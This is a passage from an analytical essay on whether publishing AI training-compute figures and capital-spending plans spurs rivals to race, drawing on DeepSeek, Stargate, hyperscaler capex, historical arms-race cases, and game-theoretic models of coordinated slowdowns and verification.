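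xAI's second Memphis site fits the timing better. SemiAnalysis dates its start to 7 March 2025, when xAI bought a warehouse there, about six weeks after the Stargate announcement. But the Memphis chamber of commerce had said in December that xAI intended to expand to at least a million GPUs. The purchase may have carried out that plan on schedule. And the comparison that mattered to xAI was available from analysts in any case. SemiAnalysis projected that the new site would take xAI past Meta and Anthropic in computing capacity by the third quarter of 2025 and still leave it well behind OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*.

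Governments were more open about responding. Before an AI summit in Paris that February, French President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, mostly from private and foreign investors, and presented it as the French equivalent of Stargate. France has about a fifth of the US population, so the two sums are close per person. Two days later, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each, roughly the size of the first Colossus.

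Macron's comparison passes the second check more clearly than anything a company said. It also passes the third, because he compared France's total with the sum announced for Stargate when almost nothing had been built. It does less well on the first and fourth. He spoke less than three weeks after Trump, and officials had been preparing the summit for months. France's total also included funding for a large campus backed by the United Arab Emirates, which was investing in AI in several countries and had a stake in Stargate through MGX. Stargate may have affected how France totaled and presented its commitments without bringing in much additional money.

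The evidence does not show that companies increased their investment to match Stargate. Governments plausibly did, though they may have matched the announced sum more than the actual spending.

Later events at Abilene show that an announced sum is only loosely tied to what gets built. By March 2026 the developer, Crusoe, had finished two of the eight buildings planned for OpenAI and Oracle and expected to finish the rest by the end of the year, so the site was behind the schedule reported in 2024. OpenAI had considered expanding the site but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* that Microsoft then took on two more buildings next door, with their own 900-megawatt power plant. Microsoft was taking a project that its rival had turned down, though someone who saw only the expansion beside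 OpenAI might think Microsoft was trying to match it.

### DeepSeek's low training cost

Colossus and Stargate were announcements of unusually large efforts. DeepSeek's figure was unusual because it was small. In its technical report on V3, published in late December 2024, the Chinese company said that training had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 modified to comply with US export rules. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

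2.788 million hours × $2 ≈ $5.58 million

Meta had reported 30.8 million H100-hours for the largest of its Llama 3.1 models that July, eleven times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek also published its model's active parameter count (N), 37 billion, and the number of training tokens (D), 14.8 trillion. The formula 6 × N × D gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so readers could check that its reported GPU-hours were credible.

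Many people took DeepSeek's figure of $5.58 million as the cost of catching up with American laboratories. DeepSeek reported that this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, chip purchases and the teacher model, which Casper and colleagues say belongs in the total. A rival that budgeted $6 million to do the same would have run out of money long before its final run.

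This case reverses the usual worry about race-signaling. If rivals spend more when they see large figures, they might conclude from a small one that they were overspending. A developer hoping to slow the race might therefore want to publicize cheap training runs.

Investors did react, but only a month after the cost figure became public in December. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value, about 17 percent. By then DeepSeek had also released R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January, and its free app had become the most downloaded in the United States. As with GPT-3, specialists could read the number from the start, but it got wide attention only when the public had something to try.

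Companies kept spending after Nvidia's shares fell. Two days after the fall, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for infrastructure spending, but he still expected heavy investment to be an advantage. A week later Alphabet said it would spend $75 billion that year, and Amazon followed with a plan to spend over $100 billion. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the capital expenditure of large technology companies at $245 billion for 2024 and more than $275 billion for the first three quarters of 2025, a yearly rate about 50 percent higher.

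Companies can't easily cancel half-built data centers, so orders already placed could explain why nobody cut spending in 2025, but not why budgets rose much further in 2026. Microsoft's Satya Nadella offered another reason, the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource can rise when it is used more efficiently because people find more uses for it. The argument is reasonable, but Nadella also had an interest in defending Microsoft's $80 billion of spending.

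DeepSeek may have changed the pace of releases more than the size of budgets. Altman wrote that R1 was impressive, particularly for the price, that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and that more compute was now more important than ever. Earlier releases can leave less time for testing, so his response bears on the other half of the race-signaling hazard, which is that developers take less care. He didn't say which releases he meant or what, if anything, OpenAI would skip. Because he praised the model and its price together, it is unclear how much the price alone mattered.

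There is no support for the claim that DeepSeek's cost figure led rivals to spend less, or that it led them to spend more, and their spending totals are evidence against a cut. DeepSeek plausibly affected OpenAI's release dates, but the model it released is a more likely cause than the cost figure.

### Spending plans for 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $410 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2025 and by the end of April planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77 percent. These are Financial Times figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Bloomberg's count for 2025, reported in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), is $359 billion, and from that base spending would double. The companies define capex differently. According to *Hyperscaler Capex Guidance Passes $700B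 for 2026* (2026), Amazon quotes cash spending, while Microsoft and Meta include some leases.

Fitzgerald (2026) tracked the companies' forecasts through the year in *Follow the CAPEX*. The figures below for the start of the year, July and October are his, and those for April come from Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) and Yahoo Finance.

| Plans for 2026, in billions of dollars | Start of year | April | July | October |
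|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | up to 190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (outside estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |

The dates of the companies' announcements don't fit well with the common description of an arms race in which each announcement forces the next. Angelo (2026) reports that Alphabet gave its first forecast on a Wednesday in February and Amazon gave its larger one the next day, but Amazon can't have planned $200 billion overnight. In April, Microsoft and Alphabet gave the same figure, $190 billion, on the same evening, so neither was likely responding to the other's announcement. These companies publish together because their reporting calendars coincide.

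Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft revised their spending forecasts in different directions between April and July, though a revision made three months after a rival's news could be a response to it. Amazon added $20 billion and Alphabet up to $15 billion, while Microsoft's forecast fell by $15 billion, if its two figures cover the same spending. In October, Microsoft cut its forecast by another $5 billion because outside companies were late delivering capacity.

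Executives mostly explained the spending by demand. Google's cloud revenue grew 63 percent in the first quarter, Amazon's 28 percent and Microsoft Azure's 40 percent, as Fortune (2026) reports. By the third quarter Google's cloud growth had reached 103 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. In the autumn Amazon's managers told investors that they saw a strong link between customers' AI spending and the company's other cloud sales, and that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. Meta said its Muse models take a great deal of computing power to run. In the remarks Fitzgerald quotes from these calls, no executive cites a competitor's budget as a reason for the spending.

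An executive's silence about rivals is only weak evidence that they didn't influence the company's spending. Telling shareholders "we are spending this because Google is" would sound reckless, and competition lawyers would probably advise against it.

Higher prices account for some of the increase. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed $25 billion of the company's $190 billion budget to more expensive memory chips. That 13 percent buys no additional computing power. Meta also cited higher prices when it raised its forecast by $10 billion in April. The companies are partly causing these price rises by bidding against each other. When suppliers can't quickly make more chips, one company's larger order raises the price of the same hardware for the others, so their budgets go up together even if none of them has read another's forecast.

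Cheap capital explains less of the spending than it once might have. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares that quarter. Its share price fell about 11 percent in the hours after it published its results. It kept its 2026 forecast and said that spending would rise significantly in 2027. Pleasing shareholders therefore doesn't seem to be the main motive.

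Investors appear to expect companies to match their rivals' spending. When Alphabet raised its spending forecast to as much as $205 billion in July, its shares fell 7 percent the next day, and those of other large data center companies also fell. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* attributes this to worry about how much the industry would have to spend to keep pace. But investors might equally have sold the rivals' shares because they thought Alphabet was merely taking business from those companies.

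R&D World argues that in the AI arms race, a company that underinvests when its rivals don't can fall behind in capacity, talent and customers. On that account, what a company should spend depends on what it believes its rivals are spending, so news about them can change its plans. Eiswert, a fund manager at T. Rowe Price, instead calls aggressive investment the dominant strategy whatever competitors do. If he is right, a company would spend the money regardless of a rival's announcement, so a race-signaling hazard is possible only on R&D World's account.

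Claims that AI companies overinvest call for similar caution. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI companies as competing for a few dominant positions. It finds that they invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount, or about three times where demand responds less to price. The model is fitted to company accounts and disclosed deals. The excess in the model comes from the competition for dominant positions, and the result doesn't show whether hiding budgets would reduce it.

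*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds a sharp change in spending by Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft in 2023 but no comparable increase at Apple, though Apple saw the same announcements. Apple doesn't sell cloud computing and wasn't competing to train the largest models, so this difference supports the prediction that close rivals react more than distant ones. It supports the explanation that customer demand drove the spending just as well, because Apple had no cloud customers waiting for chips.

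The evidence doesn't support the claim that the 2026 spending increase was a response to published budgets. Rivalry surely affects how much these companies spend. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes their capex as partly defensive, since a cloud company that stops investing may lose customers and partnerships with model developers. But customers threaten to leave when capacity is missing, and a cloud company learns this from its own sales staff rather than from rivals' budgets.

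SpaceX's spending plan may provide a clearer test of whether rivals respond to announced budgets. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on the Colossus data centers in 2027, up from $88 billion this year and more than any of the four companies plans to spend in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and others had already said that their budgets would grow in 2027, so an increase alone would be weak evidence that they were responding to SpaceX. The evidence would be stronger if a company revised its budget soon after SpaceX's plan became known, while its sales forecast stayed the same.

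### What limits a response

A rival that wants to match a cluster needs chips, power and a building. OpenAI had trouble in 2024 because its supplier couldn't move faster, and Microsoft did in 2026 because others delivered late. When supply is short, rivals may respond to a race signal by requesting more, bidding higher and signing longer contracts, with little change in how many chips anyone has running that year. Researchers would then miss the effect if they counted only completed clusters, and overstate it if they looked only at spending.

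Long contracts also reduce the effect of competitors' later announcements. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its capex for the year, although these cover energy and inventory as well as computing equipment. Much of what it will build over the next few years is already decided. A competitor's announcement can still affect spending that Alphabet hasn't committed, or its decisions about renewing contracts.

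Suppliers pass information between rivals even when the rivals say nothing. In January 2026, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) treated the investment plan of TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, as an early indicator of demand across the industry, because TSMC talks closely with all the large cloud companies. TSMC planned to spend about $54 billion, 32 percent more than in 2025. That figure was public before the cloud companies gave their own forecasts, so the general direction of those forecasts was not very surprising.

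Shortages also mean that when one developer holds back, another can take the capacity, as Microsoft did with the buildings in Abilene that OpenAI had declined. If the market had idle chips, one developer's restraint would reduce the total in use, but during a shortage another developer is usually waiting to take what it gives up.

### Evidence from documents and larger samples

Internal documents could establish companies' motives, but few recent ones are public. Kevin Scott's 2019 email about Google's lead in training became public only years later, through the US antitrust case against Google. The closest recent equivalent is OpenAI's memo to investors, which estimates Anthropic's capacity. It shows that OpenAI tracks a rival's capacity closely and thinks investors care about the comparison. But companies raising money have an incentive to point to a rival's scale, so even a memo that did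 name that scale as the reason for an investment would have to be read with caution.

No published study appears to have estimated how AI developers' investment responds to rivals' announced clusters or budgets. The closest work on AI, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), uses an event study of model releases to measure each company's exposure to AI, or "AI beta", and compares this with capex in the following quarters. Companies with higher AI betas in September 2025 increased their capex more, with each additional unit of beta associated with about 9 percent more growth after controlling for industry and other characteristics. This fits the idea that companies invest when new models affect their business, but it can't show that the releases caused the investment. The study also doesn't measure disclosures about compute.

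Studies of other industries find that companies respond to each other. *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (Bustamante and Frésard, 2021) compares firms that sell in the same product market. These firms may invest at the same time because demand rises for all of them. To separate that effect from a response to competitors, the study uses the fact that companies pick up knowledge from other firms located near them. An event in one firm's home area can change that firm's investment without directly affecting a competitor based elsewhere, and the study looks at what the distant competitor then does.

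In Bustamante and Frésard's 2017 draft, firms raised their investment by 10 percent when their competitors' investment rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. The effect was stronger in concentrated markets, which frontier AI resembles. It was also stronger among smaller firms with less precise information, a description that doesn't fit Google or Microsoft. The results fit a model in which managers treat competitors' spending as a clue about how good the market is. On this view, a developer that published its training scale would signal to rivals that the investment is worthwhile, as OpenAI may have done for Google and DeepMind with GPT-3.

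Competitors' share prices can also mislead managers. *Ripple Effects of Noise on Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues, 2016) finds that firms cut investment when those prices fall for reasons unrelated to the business. The effect is weaker where managers have better information of their own. That may be why the technology companies kept spending when Nvidia's shares fell sharply over DeepSeek. They knew their own cloud sales, and their engineers could read DeepSeek's report.

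The most direct evidence on announcements comes from the paper industry. In *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, Christensen and Caves (1997) studied which of their announced capacity expansions North American companies later abandoned, across eleven branches of the industry. When rivals unexpectedly announced projects of their own, a company was more likely to abandon its project in branches with many competitors, but more likely to finish it in more concentrated branches.

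The word "unexpectedly" matters because a training-scale figure can affect a rival only if the rival didn't expect it. The difference between the two kinds of market counts against the hope, from deterrence theory, that a huge announcement will scare competitors away. Frontier AI has few developers, and if they behave like the companies in the concentrated branches, a surprising announcement will make them readier to finish the clusters they have started. Spare capacity pushed paper prices down, which gave mills a reason to give up. AI companies have even less reason to abandon a project, because they can still sell nearly all the computing power they can get.

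## What shared knowledge of training scale makes possible

Sharing training-scale figures has three main benefits. A rival may learn that a developer's training is smaller than it had feared. Developers that would slow down only if others did can learn what the others are doing, which they need to know to slow down themselves. And a government that hears about a large training run in advance has time to prepare for the model. History and recent theory give some idea of when publishing a figure would bring these benefits.

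### Correcting exaggerated fears

In March 1909 the British government warned Parliament that Germany might be secretly speeding up its construction of dreadnoughts, the new battleships that had made older ones obsolete. As Arthur Marder recounts in *From the Dreadnought to Scapa Flow* (1961), the Admiralty expected Germany to have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912 and thought 21 possible. Germany had nine by then, including battlecruisers.

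The scare led Britain to build more battleships. The Admiralty had asked for six that year, while two ministers who wanted to save money, David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, had argued for four. The opposition took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", and the government built eight. The misjudgment doesn't explain the whole increase, because when the government approved the last four in July, it also cited Italian and Austrian plans. Still, if Britain had had a figure it trusted, it might have built two to four fewer battleships.

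In 1909, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval program, correctly predicted that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts in late 1912. The British weren't willing to take his word for it. Their foreign secretary, Edward Grey, suggested that each country let the other's naval attachés look at the ships in its yards, but Germany refused. Tirpitz's figure was public before Britain approved the last four ships, but it did little to calm the scare because nobody outside Germany could check it.

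The American "missile gap" took longer to correct. In 1958 US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by about 1962. They lowered their estimate to between 50 and 100 launchers by June 1961, and to between 10 and 25 that September, after studying photographs from the first spy satellites. The true number was four. President Eisenhower had doubted the gap for years, partly because of pictures from U-2 spy planes, but he kept the flights secret, so he couldn't use the pictures to answer his critics. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

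Even the satellite photographs didn't stop the American buildup. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Photographs of a few launchers couldn't show how many the Soviet Union would build next. But Desmond Ball argues in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that the size of the missile force was largely a compromise between McNamara, the Air Force and Congress. If he is right, better information would have reduced the arsenal less than McNamara suggested.

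The atomic bomb project is the clearest case of a race that continued after one side learned that the other had dropped out. The United States started the project mainly because it feared a German bomb. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany was nowhere near having one. The Americans carried on at full speed and tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

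Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project when he heard that Germany had given up on building a bomb, asked his colleagues why they were staying. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he writes that the most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some were worried about their careers. AI developers with paying customers also have reasons to keep spending that don't depend on a rival, so learning that the rival trains at a smaller scale than they thought removes only one of their reasons.

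Rivals can also guess too low. Publication corrects errors in both directions, so it calms a race only if rivals tend to overestimate each other. The evidence on that for AI is mixed. OpenAI's disclosed capacity for the end of 2024 and Anthropic's correction about Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both below outside estimates, but OpenAI's memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity well above what reported spending implied.

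Large overestimates seem most likely between countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying for the opposite view comes from the tech industry. They compare this with earlier cases where groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats, and they warn that the story could become true if China comes to believe it has to race. If Americans could check figures for Chinese training runs, those figures might be as useful as Grey's inspections would have been.

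They also note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. Compute is easier to count than capability, but a compute total doesn't show how efficiently a developer uses its chips. An American official who distrusted China could accept a low figure for Chinese compute and still worry about China's algorithms.

### Slowing down if others do

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. It dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

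A company with such a policy needs to know whether it leads. If Anthropic believed its closest rival was one month behind when the gap was nine months, it might rush ahead even though it had time to stop. Publishing its own training compute wouldn't help it avoid this mistake, because it lacks information about its rivals. Each company's disclosure benefits the others, which is one reason to expect companies to disclose too little.

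Showing that you lead can also encourage rivals to chase you. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a company can pull others toward safer practices more strongly when it is ahead, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes this as an admission that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei also admits.

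Most recent proposals for slowing down together don't call for compute figures. According to Fudenberg and Koh, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" without mentioning compute, as controlling when developers build AIs above a certain level of capability.

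In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, would work inside each company with the same sort of access as its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

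He calls the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. The second step would need some measure of progress, and compute is an obvious candidate, though publishing compute totals isn't one of the steps.

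In his second essay, from November, he proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Publishing compute is again not among them. He also welcomes a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't require either country to reveal its training scale. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to go further and use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

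*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes that AI developers publish their compute usage, safety results and incident counts, much as banks publish information about their risks under the Basel III rules. Belfield's list of things to share before training includes the expected FLOP. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that developers stop together when tests find dangerous capabilities, regardless of how much compute went into the model.

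People who want to slow AI down care mainly about what models can do, so they emphasize evaluators and tests. Compute has the advantage that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, gain little by cheating, and lose little if a rival cheats. Knowing a rival's training scale mostly affects trust and the last two conditions. If a company finds out early that a rival has sped up, it can respond before it falls far behind.

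### How quickly a rival must find out

Fudenberg and Koh work out how late that discovery can come. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, described earlier, two firms can race at speed 1 or keep pace with safety research, which advances at a slower speed g. One part of the paper assumes that a firm's new technology stays hidden until the firm deploys it, after a delay L. A firm that secretly starts racing gains 1 − g on its rival for every unit of time, so when the rival finds out, the lead is:

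lead = L × (1 − g)

If safety research moves at half of full speed, a six-month delay gives the cheating firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. The rival then starts racing too but never closes the gap, and the cheater earns more until a disaster ends both firms' profits.

To see when cheating pays, take the values from one of the paper's examples. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, the firm discounts the future at a rate of 3, and g is ½. Keeping pace forever is then worth 0.4. Suppose also, to keep the sum simple, that the danger of disaster is a constant λ whenever technology is ahead of safety. With k = 1.5 + λ, cheating is worth:

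(1 − e^(−kL)) ÷ k + e^(−kL) ÷ (2 + λ)

The first term covers the time before the rival notices and the second the time after. Setting the total equal to 0.4 gives the longest delay at which restraint can last:

| Danger of disaster (λ) | Longest delay (L) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None; restraint fails even if rivals notice at once |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

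The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison between rows matters. When the danger rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, firms can sustain restraint despite a discovery delay seven times as long. Faster discovery therefore makes a difference only when the danger is in the middle of the range, because firms race regardless when it is lower and can hold back without seeing much when it is higher.

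A training total published with the model or later comes too late to shorten this delay. A figure published during the run could shorten it, but only if someone checked it, because a firm that had secretly begun to race would report the same modest number as one that hadn't. Fudenberg and Koh therefore point to embedded evaluators, who can see a company's internal progress before deployment.

Inaccurate figures might even cause a race. In the model, restraint lasts in the middle of the range because each firm will race forever if it sees the other depart from the agreed pace, and because neither misreads what it sees. Outside estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of three. A firm that relied on them could wrongly conclude that its rival had departed from the agreed pace and start racing.

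Verified compute figures would also give developers less information than the firms in the model have, since those firms observe each other's capabilities. A real developer could keep its compute flat, as promised, and still race by improving its algorithms.

### Why rivals may distrust a warning

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines a related problem in which two competing labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because the labs fear losing their place in the race, they set their risk threshold for acting so high that even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. A lab that shares evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can also undermine trust in any evidence the labs share. A warning is most credible to a rival that is close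 to being able to verify the evidence itself.

A simple calculation shows why checking matters so much. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some danger is imminent. A lab that has found real danger always reports it, but a lab that has found none sends a false warning half the time, hoping to slow the rival down. After a warning, the rival should put the chance of danger at:

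0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

It still thinks the warning is probably false. If it can examine the evidence and would catch nine out of ten false warnings, its estimate that the warning is true rises to 83 percent when the warning passes.

There is the same reason to doubt training-scale figures. A developer has reason to overstate its compute if it wants to impress investors or scare off competitors, as Khrushchev did with his missiles, or to understate it if it wants competitors to relax, as the British suspected Tirpitz of doing with his ships. A sensible rival that can't check a figure moves its own estimate only part of the way toward it. Unverified figures therefore put less pressure on rivals to match them than verified ones do, but they also reassure rivals less.

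Chinese state media received Amodei's September proposal with this kind of suspicion. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global governance. The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei also favors restricting sales of advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express reports.

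Even a danger that everyone can see may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A limited disaster makes the players see the technology as more dangerous but doesn't change the reward for winning. A player that believes its odds are better than its rival's may respond by speeding up. According to the paper, a disaster would slow the race only if it were severe enough to bring in new rules, such as liability for harm, that change what the players stand to gain.

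### Time to prepare

Governments used to learn about a powerful new model from the company's blog post. Belfield worries that governments will respond too late or overreact with badly judged restrictions. If governments knew when a large training run would finish, public AI safety institutes could set aside staff to test the model, and police and cybersecurity agencies could plan for its misuse. Public notice would also let schools, universities and job centers prepare.

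Besides showing whether a run will cross a compute threshold, the expected FLOP helps a government check the company's other claims. Compute, training time, amount of data and expected capability should be consistent with each other, which makes it harder to falsify any one of them. Suppose a company declares a six-month run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 of the chips that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. On the assumptions used earlier, that cluster can do about 5 × 10^26 FLOP a month, so the run should take two months, and six months would allow 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The cluster may have other work to do, but the government now has a reason to ask about the discrepancy.

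Belfield thinks the paperwork would be a small burden, since companies already hold the information. He accepts that they may regard it as commercially sensitive, because competitors could use it to infer a company's costs and likely performance. He also notes that publishing it or giving it to a government shouldn't raise competition-law concerns. A private exchange among a select group of competitors might, so developers can't safely reassure one another that way.

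Training compute is probably the least useful part of advance notice of a new model for anyone preparing for its effects. A government that judged GPT-5 by its training compute would have expected something weaker than GPT-4.5. The release date and expected capabilities matter more to a testing team or a police force. Confidential reporting could provide most of the benefit of notice, because agencies don't need rivals to see the compute figure. Schools and job centers do need public notice, but "a much more capable model is due in the spring" would help them more than a count of training operations.

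### What silence gives away

Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to look for foreign responses to his work. Two years before, he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. He found no responses, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission, though it had been the most exciting subject in their field. He concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

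American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, mainly to avoid helping Germany. This protected their methods, but an attentive reader could infer from the missing papers that the physicists thought the subject important.

It is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter mattered. By the end of 1941, Soviet spies had already obtained British findings on the feasibility of a bomb, as David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). The Soviet government restarted its uranium research in September 1942 and might have done so without the letter. American secrecy was much more effective at home, where most members of Congress didn't know what they were paying for. Secrecy about AI training could likewise keep the public uninformed while rivals with money and good contacts find out anyway.

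Flyorov could draw his conclusion because the silence was new. Most leading developers already withhold their training compute, so one more missing figure reveals little. A developer that had always published and then stopped just before a large run would reveal more, although rivals couldn't be sure whether it was hiding an impressive figure or a disappointing one. If a developer publishes only good news, rivals soon learn to treat a missing figure as bad news. To avoid giving such hints, a developer has to decide in advance whether to publish and stick to that decision, even when it would rather withhold the figure.

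### Bostrom and Christiano on openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He thinks that sharing safety techniques and goals is plausibly good, but that sharing code and science, and possibly capabilities, could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety. If rivals are close behind, the developer may be unable to win if it uses any safety method that takes time or reduces performance.

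Bostrom's argument is weaker for a compute figure than for code. Published code directly shortens the leader's lead, but a FLOP total shortens it only if rivals respond by spending more. If a developer is six months ahead and the figure prompts a rival to catch up by one month, the developer still has five months for precautions. The argument is strongest when rivals are already close, since the same one-month gain would halve a two-month lead.

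*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In Gan's model, three labs race through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule limiting their research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings at once, they would slow to the same pace as under the rule, because no lab could get ahead by working faster and each would bear all the danger that its own research added.

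The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of openness. Bostrom considers openness that shrinks a lead but leaves the reward for rushing, while Gan considers complete and immediate openness, which removes that reward. Disclosing training scale reveals far less than the labs in Gan's analysis share. A rival that learns a developer's FLOP total doesn't get its findings, so the developer can still gain by going faster. Gan also finds that one lab holding back achieves much less than a common rule.

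In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that sharing information about what existing models can and can't do reduces risk overall, even though it may attract investment. Developers that underestimate their models take too few precautions, and outsiders need the same information to make good policy. He also thought that faster progress in building agents from existing models might do little harm, because slow progress now would allow a more sudden jump later.

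His argument supports publishing test results more than compute totals, since nobody can tell from a FLOP count what a model can do. His case is stronger now than when he wrote, because developers already spend so heavily that publishing another compute figure is less likely to attract extra money. But Amodei argues that since about the summer of 2026 AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors. If so, any acceleration from a disclosure does more harm than it did in 2023, because it leaves less time for safety work when that work is most needed.

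### When the benefits outweigh the pressure to match

Amodei hopes that slowing down could buy an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. That gives a rough way to compare the two sides. Suppose that disclosing a figure would lead a rival to build its next model a month sooner. Suppose also that disclosure makes a one-year joint slowdown more likely. It is then worth the risk, counting only time, if it raises the chance of the slowdown by more than:

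1 month ÷ 12 months ≈ 8 percentage points

A single company that posts its FLOP total on the day of a release is unlikely to achieve that. Nobody can check the number, it arrives too late to reveal cheating, and no other company has promised to do anything in return. If the figure also shows close rivals that they are slightly behind, disclosing it probably makes the race worse on balance. Announcing a future cluster before construction starts probably does too, unless it is part of an agreement to limit such clusters.

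Exchanging verified figures while training runs are still going could plausibly be worthwhile, provided that the developers involved already consider the danger serious and have said they would slow down together. Exchanging figures can't create that willingness. Sharing is also worthwhile when a rival badly overestimates a developer's training scale and can confirm the lower number, as Britain could have done in 1909 if Germany had opened its shipyards. Where rivals already know roughly what the figure will be, publishing it puts little pressure on them to match it, so even a modest benefit to regulators or the public justifies publishing it.

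## Choosing what to disclose, to whom and when

A developer that doesn't want to publish an exact figure can instead publish a range, announce only that a run crossed a threshold, wait a year before publishing, pool its figure with other developers', report to a regulator in confidence, or have an outside auditor check its records. These options are listed from most to least revealing.

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to disclose some information publicly and some privately. As Belfield recounts, they promised to be publicly transparent about how they manage risk, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They promised to share more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments. Each company could judge for itself what counted as disproportionate.

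### Exact figures and ranges

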